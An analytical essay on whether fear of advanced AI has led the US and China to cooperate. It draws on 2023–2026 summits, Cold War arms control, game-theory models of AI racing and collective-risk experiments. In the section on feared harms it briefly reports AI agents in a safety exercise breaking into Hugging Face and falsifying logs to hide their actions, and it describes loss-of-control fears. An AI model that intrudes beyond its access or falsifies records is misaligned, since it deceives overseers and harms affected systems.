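# Has shared fear of advanced AI made rival powers cooperate? The evidence from recent summits

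## What is being claimed, and what would count as real cooperation?

On 19 November 2026 the leaders of 21 Pacific Rim economies met in Shenzhen, China, where artificial intelligence (AI) came up as both a risk and an opportunity. President Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). President Donald Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He also vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate it (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Earlier that week his government had tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips (Amar Ujala, *APEC समिट*).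 Meanwhile, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, was heading for a close without its main political agreement, which had not happened since 2009, according to a columnist in La Razón.

The United States and China are rival powers, states that compete for military, economic or technological advantage. Russia is a third, though it has a smaller presence in AI. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, meaning the most capable models and the AI agents built on them (systems that take actions by themselves, such as running programs or entering websites). They also agreed to create an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Some people took this as a sign that a shared fear was leading the rivals to cooperate, while others thought it was only talk. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use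 "cooperation" to mean very different things.

### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that governments now fear AI enough to put the common danger ahead of their race to develop it. The weak version is that fear has got the rivals talking, but rivalry limits how far the talks can go.

Hardly anybody explicitly defends the strong version, and those who come closest mostly describe a mood. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory meetings of officials for Shenzhen, claimed that the members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). He was speaking for the host, which had good reason to present the summit as a success, and members can agree that AI should be safe without giving anything up. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence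 race* (Aguirre, 2026) gives a similar reading of speeches at the United Nations in September. Aguirre was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and even he treated the leaders' calls as welcome but short of a practical solution.

Better evidence for the strong version comes from May 2026. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic with exceptional hacking abilities, had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the paper that the Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in such a dialogue, but that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". If he is right, fear of a model made a reluctant government more willing to talk, but his account shows no change beyond that. In the same article,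 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they regarded the contest as winner-take-all.

Many more people hold the weak version, including the US official most closely involved, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In a speech on 10 November, he presented the AI talks as a guard against shared risks and also said that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also professed AI's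 value for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, was more pessimistic. He thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the relationship would allow, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is also consistent with the weak version, since it attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophe but does not predict a slowdown.

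Some people reject both versions. Zhu (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, found "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in Shenzhen and little concrete progress in the three-way meeting of Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, dismissed the September summit as mainly a conversation about trade and resources. That goes too far, since the two governments did announce a dialogue, but it is fair to ask why they agreed to talk.

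Both governments have also at times rejected the fear itself. In September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", and China's foreign ministry complained of "narratives of threat", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. About two months later Trump told an audience in Shenzhen to be careful with the technology, so his rhetoric has changed too quickly to be a reliable guide to his policy.

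### What people fear

Loss of human control is the most drastic of the feared harms. A system more capable than people might pursue aims that nobody intended and resist attempts to stop it. CBS News described the long-term worry as a superintelligence, or theoretical AI smarter than any person, that comes to see humans as rivals for essential resources. Confusingly, the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. ABC News reported that one Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade at 10 percent. That number is one person's judgement, and analysts disagree widely about it.

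AI-run cyberattacks are less speculative. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. A small Californian security team used AI tools to build a simulated attack that took full control of an account on WeChat, China's main messaging and payment app, in seconds. Thorbecke reported in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the app's owner, Tencent, fixed the flaw after the team disclosed it.

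One fear about people misusing AI is that a model might give a small group expertise in biological weapons that used to require trained specialists. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* summarises an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named bioterrorism among the serious risks, along with cyberattack, loss of control and economic disruption.

The remaining fear is that AI could accidentally start or widen a war between states. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation. He also conceded that the field still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error would lead to such a war or widen it. A cyberattack by a runaway AI agent could also cause conflict if the victim thought the other government was responsible.

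Washington and Beijing fear only some of the same things. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who argued that China's leaders do not regard AI as an existential threat. He reasoned that Chinese companies have limited computing power, so the point at which AI systems improve themselves beyond human control looks far away to them, and that Beijing worries more about AI helping a mass movement against the Communist Party. An essay by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, shows similar priorities. According to Thorbecke, Chen ranked threats to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations first, then cyber threats, and did not mention extinction.

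On the other side, CBS News reports that Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June, and that Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, has written that the danger of human extinction is growing by the day. Still, cyberattack is the harm that appears most clearly on both governments' lists, and it is the fear they are most likely to really share. Some American politicians doubt even that much common ground. Representative Kat Cammack, a Republican, argued that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", as The Week reported.

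### The meetings, and what their statements are worth in law

Governments voice these fears at meetings with different purposes. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), the forum that met in Shenzhen, has 21 members, which it calls economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part alongside China. It is moving very slowly towards its long-standing goal of a free trade zone around the Pacific, but Castillo and Kurtenbach credited it with keeping its members talking through wars and trade disputes. The G20 consists of nineteen countries, most of them large economies, plus the European Union and the African Union. The United States hosts its December 2026 summit in Miami. A COP, or conference of the parties, is the yearly meeting of the states that have joined the 1992 UN climate convention. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble, and its spring and autumn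 meetings gather finance ministers and central bank governors.

A leaders' statement from APEC or the G20 is not legally binding. States bind themselves by treaty when they intend to create legal duties and then ratify the text through their own legal procedures. Leaders who issue a joint statement do neither, so no court will enforce it and the next government can drop it without notice. A COP, a conference of the parties to a treaty, has a firmer legal basis, but much of what it adopts is also political rather than legally binding.

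APEC, the G20 and the COPs also work by consensus, meaning they adopt a text only if no participating state objects. This pulls the wording towards what the most reluctant member will accept. After a meeting of two leaders, there may be no common text, only a summary published by each government, called a readout. The two readouts can differ on what the leaders agreed.

### Five levels of cooperation

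Most cases of cooperation between rivals fit into one of five levels, and the history of arms control and diplomacy has an example of each.

1. Shared words: the rivals describe a danger in the same terms. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Neither gave up a weapon by saying so.
2. Standing talks: officials meet on a schedule, whether or not there is a crisis. American and Chinese ministers met every year from 2009 to 2016 in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue.
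3. Exchange of warnings or information: each side tells the other things it needs to know. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.
4. Restraint: a state gives up, at some cost, an action that it would otherwise have taken. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced deep withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty and no inspectors.
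5. Restraint that the other side can check: the promise comes with verification, meaning ways for each side to find out whether the other keeps it. Under a treaty of 1987 the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each visited the other's sites.

States do not have to reach these levels in order. The withdrawals of 1991 needed no long negotiation, and talks can run for years without producing any restraint. Reaching a lower level may also help states reach a higher one. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University argued before the September summit that the two leaders "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI threatens both countries, The Week reported. That hope is reasonable, but acknowledging a risk does not itself require a leader to give anything up.

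### Why a kept promise may prove little

When two rivals sign an agreement and both keep it, the agreement looks like a success. In the early 1990s, several scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes and Oran Young, were optimistic about cooperation because they observed that states mostly obeyed their treaties, even though hardly anyone punished violators. They attributed breaches to unclear texts, a lack of capacity, or social and economic change, and concluded that better management would do more for cooperation than threats.

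In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom largely accepted that states obey their treaties, but not that this shows they would obey demanding ones. States choose which treaties to make, and if they mostly choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway, they will comply with those even if they would break a demanding one.

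Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either place and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have probably switched to easier pieces, so her count can't show whether rehearsals matter unless she accounts for the difficulty of the music.

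For treaties, the counterpart of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. Ideally, depth would be the share of the possible gains from perfect cooperation that an agreement captures. Since those gains are hard to estimate, Downs and colleagues instead measure how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For a tariff treaty, this is the gap between the tariff it allows and the tariff that would have existed without it. An analyst can estimate the tariff without the treaty from the level on the day of signing or by extending the earlier trend, though Downs and colleagues admit that both estimates are crude.

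Depth matters because the temptation to cheat grows with it. In their worked example, two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they had no treaty. A state that cheats enjoys a one-off gain, and the other then punishes it by suspending the treaty for *n* periods. Roughly, the treaty holds as long as

gain from cheating once ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × value of the treaty per period

where δ measures how much a state values the next period's benefits compared with today's. They set δ at 0.95. Two periods of punishment then suffice to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. But even the threat of permanent punishment cannot protect a cut deeper than 37.19 percent. The sum in brackets never exceeds 19, however long the punishment, while the temptation to cheat rises faster than the value of the treaty.

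Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with shallow agreements in themselves. Such agreements can be very useful when neither side has much reason to cheat. This may be true of an agreement to warn the other side that a runaway AI agent is attacking a power grid and that no government ordered the attack, because both sides are better off if the warning arrives. A promise to develop AI more slowly is a harder case, because each side gains if only the other keeps it.

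The La Razón columnist made a related point about Shenzhen, where Trump, Xi and Putin pledged to increase the supply of refined fuels. War had disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and all three wanted more fuel on the market. The columnist wrote that this sort of agreement is little evidence of whether powers will share the costs of a common problem.

### Four tests

Four questions can help show whether shared fear of AI led to real cooperation. Did the state act differently from how it would have acted anyway? Did it give up something to do so, such as money, time, secrecy or a military advantage? Can the other side check the change? And was fear of AI the reason for it?

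The test of motive is the hardest to apply, but it is necessary because governments seldom negotiate over AI alone. The Straits Times reported that in his November speech, Bessent discussed the AI talks together with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American farm products. A government might accept an AI agreement to protect a trade deal. Nobody can observe motives directly, but the timing of an agreement and whether its terms fit the feared harm offer clues. The most important clue is whether a government keeps its promise once the other benefits have gone.

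Suppose countries A and B agree that their companies will test every new advanced model for 60 days before releasing it, and that each government will send the other a summary of the results. Before the agreement, companies in A tested for 50 days on average and companies in B for 10. A year later, companies in both countries test for 60 days, and both governments have sent their summaries.

Since the agreement was signed, testing times have risen by 10 days in A and 50 in B. But testing times in A were already growing by 5 days a year and would probably have reached 55 days anyway, so the agreement added only about 5 days there. Companies in B now release their models seven weeks later than they otherwise would and lose sales to competitors in A, who start their tests slightly earlier and are barely affected.

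Both governments would find compliance hard to check. Release dates are public, but the date testing began is not, and a company could use an untested model internally for months. Unless the agreement gives inspectors access to the test records, each government has to take the other's word.

Suppose the two governments signed three weeks after an AI agent shut down hospitals in both countries. The timing suggests that their motive was fear, but on the same day A also lifted a ban on selling advanced chips to B. If A later restores the ban and companies in B immediately return to 10 days of testing, the chips were probably the reason. If they keep testing for 60 days, fear becomes the more convincing explanation.

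So the two countries cooperate to different degrees under the same text. Both exchange information. B also practises restraint, though A cannot properly check it, and A has given up almost nothing. An observer who counted only broken promises would rate them equally, because neither has broken any.

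## Does a danger shared by rivals make them cooperate?

A government can greatly fear advanced AI and still race to build it, because if it holds back alone, it falls behind its rival and removes only part of the danger, since the rival continues. A simple numerical game shows how strong the fear must be to outweigh this incentive to race.

### A game of restraint and racing

States A and B each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each ends up with 0. A state that races alone gains 10 in military and economic advantage, and the other loses 10. If both race, these gains and losses cancel out. Racing can also cause a catastrophe, in which each state loses 100. The probability of catastrophe is p1 if one state races, p2 if both do, and zero if neither does.

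Suppose each state weighs a risk by its average cost, so that a 5 percent chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of 5. If A expects B to restrain, A gets 0 by restraining and 10 − 100·p1 by racing. It therefore restrains when

100·p1 > 10

If A expects B to race, A gets −10 − 100·p1 by restraining and −100·p2 by racing. It then restrains only when

100·(p2 − p1) > 10

A state that expects its rivals to hold back weighs all the danger it would create by racing against the advantage it would gain. If it expects them to race anyway, it weighs only the danger it would add by joining in against the disadvantage of being left behind.

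| Risk if one races (p1) | Risk if both race (p2) | A races alone | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 5 | −15 | −8 | Race, whatever B does |
| 20% | 25% | −10 | −30 | −25 | Do the same as B |
| 20% | 35% | −10 | −30 | −35 | Restrain, whatever B does |
| 5% | 20% | 5 | −15 | −20 | Do the opposite of B |

(The numbers are A's results. Mutual restraint always gives 0.)

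At 5 and 8 percent, both states know they share a danger, but it is too small to change what either does. Both race and each loses 8, although each would have been better off if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

At 20 and 25 percent, each state prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, including racing alone, but it still races if it expects the other to. Compared with racing, restraint leaves A 10 better off if B also restrains and 5 worse off if B races. A should therefore restrain if it thinks the chance of B restraining is above one third. At 12 and 13 percent, A would need to be about 82 percent sure that B will restrain. Greater fear has removed the conflict of interest, but each state must still trust the other enough to restrain.

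Of these cases, fear is enough by itself only when the risk is 20 percent with one racer and 35 percent with two, because the second racer adds so much to the danger. Although the danger is greater at 60 and 65 percent, a state that expected its rival to race would join in, because standing aside would hardly make it safer. Which case is realistic depends on the kind of danger. If each racer carried a separate 20 percent risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 36 percent, and restraint would be a state's best choice whatever its rival did. If both were likely to hit the same problem at about the same stage, a second racer would add much less risk.

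These results assume that both states believe the same numbers. Suppose A puts the risks at 20 and 25 percent, while B puts them at 5 and 8. B will race whatever A does, and if A knows this, it will race too, so the less frightened state decides the outcome for both. If A is more frightened still and puts the risks at 20 and 35 percent, it will hold back while B races, with B expecting to gain 5 and A expecting to lose 30.

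A state may distrust a rival it thinks is less afraid of AI, even if the rival is just as afraid. Kyle Chan's view that China's leaders do not see AI as an existential threat therefore matters in Washington whether or not he is right. A government's public statements of alarm do little to show how afraid it is. Each state is better off when the other restrains itself, so each has a reason to exaggerate its own fear if that would make the other trust it.

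### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how states that want only to be safe can end up threatening each other. Bars on a house's windows threaten only burglars, but many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. For example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies.

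The case of 20 and 25 percent resembles the Stag Hunt, a story Jervis took from Rousseau. Hunters who work together will catch a stag, which they all like best, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who prefers stag may still chase the rabbit because he doubts that the others understand the situation or will control themselves, or because he suspects that they doubt him.

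States can also overlook the option of cooperating. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would. He concluded that Britain should build.

Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain more from mutual cooperation, lose more if cooperation breaks down, gain less from exploiting the other side, lose less from being exploited, and expect the other side to cooperate. Fear of a common catastrophe mainly increases what they expect to lose from a breakdown. But Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drove the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over a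 crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents believed that the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

The game gives the same result. At 20 and 25 percent, if the loss from being left behind were 4 instead of 10, each state would restrain whatever the other did. But AI may increase that loss. The more powerful a government expects AI to become, the more it fears both a catastrophe and losing the race. If the catastrophe, the winner's gain and the loser's loss all double, every choice in the table stays the same. This is a serious problem for the view that better models will frighten the powers into restraint. For American officials who see the contest as winner-take-all, the reason to race grows along with the reason for caution.

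A very damaging breakdown can also produce the game called Chicken, as Jervis noted. The case of 5 and 20 percent in the table is this game. The worst outcome is for both states to race, but each still wants to race while the other gives way. Each therefore tries to convince the other that it will race no matter what, and a government that shows fear invites pressure.

Inspection can help states that are willing to cooperate if others do, and so can splitting a large bargain into small steps. Each side then sees early whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if it hasn't. But at 5 and 8 percent, inspection alone would only confirm that both sides were racing.

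Jervis argued that the dilemma is also milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. That distinction is hard to make with AI, at least in cybersecurity, where a model that finds flaws for a defender to repair can also find them for an attacker. Jervis did not think governments should always reassure their rivals. Britain in the 1930s was so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

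### A model of the AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies similar reasoning to teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The teams could be companies or countries. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a less capable team can make up the difference by cutting safety. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting safety.

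The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where *e* is the level of enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

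s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ at 1 and two teams at full enmity, each chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams the risk rises to 80 percent. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, the risk disappears. Every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, and hostile teams do so anyway.

The more surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compared cases where teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with μ at 2 and full enmity, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero in the first case, 33 percent in the second, and about 42 percent in the third. When capabilities are public, the leading team can take care if it is far ahead, but it cuts its safety if it sees a rival close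 behind.

In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge. But when rivals are less hostile and cutting corners matters more, sharing information about progress can be safer than keeping it private. With μ and enmity both at 0.5, the risk is 50 percent under ignorance, 78 percent with private knowledge and 67 percent with public knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues' result is about knowledge of capabilities, meaning who is ahead and by how much, so it is not a general argument for secrecy. They warn that secrecy can get in the way of trust and make agreements harder to reach. The teams in their model cannot inspect each other's precautions or warn each other of accidents, so the model has little bearing on those kinds of openness. A warning through the US-Chinese incident channel, for instance, need not reveal how advanced either country's best AI model is.

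The model is a deliberately simple one in which the race happens once, the winner takes the whole prize, and no team can bind itself to a safety level. Governments meet repeatedly and can punish cheating, which may make restraint easier than it is in the model. Complete ignorance is also harder to imagine now than in 2013, because companies publish test results for their AI models, though they can still hide what they have not released.

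### What people did when the loss was real

Experiments can test whether people act together against a common danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance, depending on the group, that they would all lose their remaining money.

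If every student paid €2 a round, the group would meet the target and each student would keep €20. A student who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss was 90 percent, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. Of the ten groups that played at each risk level, five reached the target at 90 percent, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. Greater danger produced more cooperation, but half of the groups failed even at 90 percent, when success would have left everyone much better off.

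The students in that experiment could see what others had paid but could not discuss a plan. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let their players communicate. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten, and ten groups played each of four versions of the game. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. Before contributing, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

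In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. A second version made the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20. Of these 20 groups, 18 avoided the loss, and 98 percent of the students contributed at least what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed, one student contributed far less than promised.

In the other two versions, the threshold was uncertain and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Cooperation collapsed, with groups contributing fewer than 80 chips on average, compared with more than 150 when they knew the threshold. All 20 groups suffered the loss, which was certain for 16 of them and at least 80 percent likely for the other four. These students had pledged slightly more than those with a known threshold, but about four in five contributed less than they pledged.

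The reason is that, with a known threshold, a student can spend €6 on a fair share and avoid losing €15 if the other nine each contribute 15 chips. With an unknown threshold, an extra chip between 100 and 200 lowers the risk by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it, plus the 5 cents that every chip earns. An expensive chip costs €1, so the student has no financial reason to buy it, although it is worth €2 to the group.

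AI looks more like the game with the unknown threshold. Governments might agree that losing control of an AI system would be terrible without knowing how capable a system must be before this could happen. Any one training run then seems to add little danger, while stopping it gives up a definite advantage. The experiment also suggests that knowing which step is dangerous may matter more for cooperation than settling whether the worst outcome would be human extinction or something less severe. Still, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of such experiments, reports that players cooperate somewhat more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

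These experiments are weak evidence about states. A student spends pocket money for an afternoon and answers to nobody, while a leader spends other people's money and has to deal with voters or party factions, generals and companies. The students were also anonymous equals, and none of them gained from another's ruin. Rival powers care about being ahead of each other, so the experiments leave out what makes their cooperation difficult. On the other hand, two governments can watch each other much more easily than ten strangers can, and they have years to reward or punish each other. It is hard to say which differences matter most. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports that Milinski has defended the game as a correct picture of the basic interaction at climate talks. That is plausible for the incentives, but states won't necessarily fail or succeed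 at the same rate as students.

### The hotline of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a test case with real rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders had trouble communicating. One message from the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took more than 12 hours to receive and translate, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). At one point President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted.

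The strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, had both argued for a direct line before the crisis, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Atlas of Crisis Communications*. The American and Soviet governments had both included better communication between leaders in their 1962 disarmament proposals, but Moscow would not separate it from the rest of its programme, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

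The United States and the Soviet Union moved quickly to set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the United States proposed the link on 12 December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. They signed a memorandum on 20 June, and the line, at first a pair of teletype connections, began working on 30 August. In 1971 the two countries agreed to add satellite circuits. No comparable scare preceded that agreement, and the new system took more than six years to enter service.

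This is good evidence that shared fear can make rivals cooperate. The fear came just before the agreement, the agreement dealt with the problem that had frightened them, and they have kept the line open ever since. But they sacrificed very little. Neither side gave up a weapon, and neither could gain much by refusing to answer a call. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped broader ones would follow.

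Leaders also used the hotline to make threats and apply pressure. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages on it. The Americans used it to prevent misunderstandings about their fleet in the Mediterranean, and the messages were part of the effort to arrange a ceasefire. But Miller points out that Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin also used it to threaten military action, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by sending warships towards Syria. In 1971 Henry Kissinger used it "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the war between India and Pakistan. Miller still considers hotlines a worthwhile insurance policy. That seems right, because leaders can make threats without a hotline but may struggle to explain an accident in time.

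Within weeks, in August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a broader agreement, a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It put real limits on testing, and each side could largely check compliance from outside the other's territory, but it allowed underground tests, which they continued. The Cuban crisis probably helped bring about the treaty, though governments had been negotiating over tests since the 1950s, partly because the public feared radioactive fallout.

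Meanwhile the arsenals grew. The United States had 25,540 warheads in 1962, 28,133 in 1963 and 31,255 at its peak in 1967, according to the US Department of Energy. The number on its land-based and submarine missiles rose from 364 in 1962 to 2,726 in 1967, according to the Historical Statistics of the United States. The Soviet stockpile rose from an estimated 3,322 warheads in 1962 to 6,129 in 1965, according to CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by an Indian disarmament coalition. The Cuban missile crisis did not cause all of this growth, since Washington had ordered many of its missiles beforehand, but it did not stop the growth either. The world total did not peak until 1986, at almost 64,500, according to The Diplomat's *Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Past and Present* (2013).

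The game helps explain how both things could happen at once. A hotline makes an arms race less likely to end in an accidental war, but winning the race is still just as attractive. Suppose a warning system cuts the risks from 20 and 25 percent to 8 and 10. If the two states were going to race anyway, each now loses 10 on average instead of 25. But racing is now the best choice for each state whatever the other does, so the safer system has also removed their reason to stop.

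## What had rivals agreed about AI before spring 2026?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, the United States and China joined several statements about AI but held only one official meeting devoted to its risks. The first agreements on AI came before any crisis like the one that frightened Washington and Moscow into setting up their hotline, so governments were responding mostly to a danger that experts predicted.

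### Bletchley and Woodside, 2023

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union joined the declaration, including the United States and China but not Russia. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned problems of control.

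Their promises were much weaker than their warnings. They agreed to study the risks together, develop "respective risk-based policies" at home and meet again in 2024. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so a government could keep its word without changing anything. The agreement therefore had almost no depth, as Downs and colleagues use the term.

China was missing from the more practical part of the summit. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union discussed safety testing with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists neither China nor any Chinese company among the participants.

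Two weeks later, on 15 November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), mentioned the talks but not the risks, and listed AI among the two countries' areas of common interest.

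The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and noted that the form and substance of the talks were still unclear. The leaders also restored military communications and set up a working group on illegal drugs at the same meeting, so it is hard to tell how much the AI talks came from fear of AI and how much from a general effort to repair relations.

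Xi also complained about American controls on exports of advanced chips to China, a dispute that would later dominate the AI talks. He called the stifling of China's technological progress "nothing but a move to contain" its development, according to the Chinese ministry. Biden said the United States would keep preventing others from using advanced American technology to undermine its security.

### Geneva, May 2024

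The talks took six months to arrange. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the first direct test of whether their governments could discuss the danger both had acknowledged at Bletchley. Two technology officials, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, led the American side. Their Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so his main job was the relationship with Washington. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

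Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes but were quickly disappointed. When the Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, the Chinese delegation treated it as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls.

The official summaries describe the same quarrel more politely. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) calls the discussion "candid and constructive" and says the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, records a "stern stance" against American "restrictions and pressure" and calls for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI.

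The two sides told each other how they were managing AI's risks at home, and both recognised that the technology was dangerous as well as useful. But neither readout gives a date for a second meeting. Geopolitechs saw "very limited consensus" and no material outcome, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) later judged that the dialogue had "failed to deliver meaningful progress".

Jake Sullivan, the former Biden adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This is an American's account of Chinese thinking, and Beijing's published statements do not go that far. At Woodside, Xi supported talks on AI but accused the United States of using export controls to contain China, which helps explain why Chinese officials might distrust the talks. The United States was ahead in advanced AI and was already restricting the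 chips China needed to catch up. A joint limit on the most capable models could have made the American lead permanent, so a Chinese official who believed Washington wanted to hold China back had good reason to ask about chips first.

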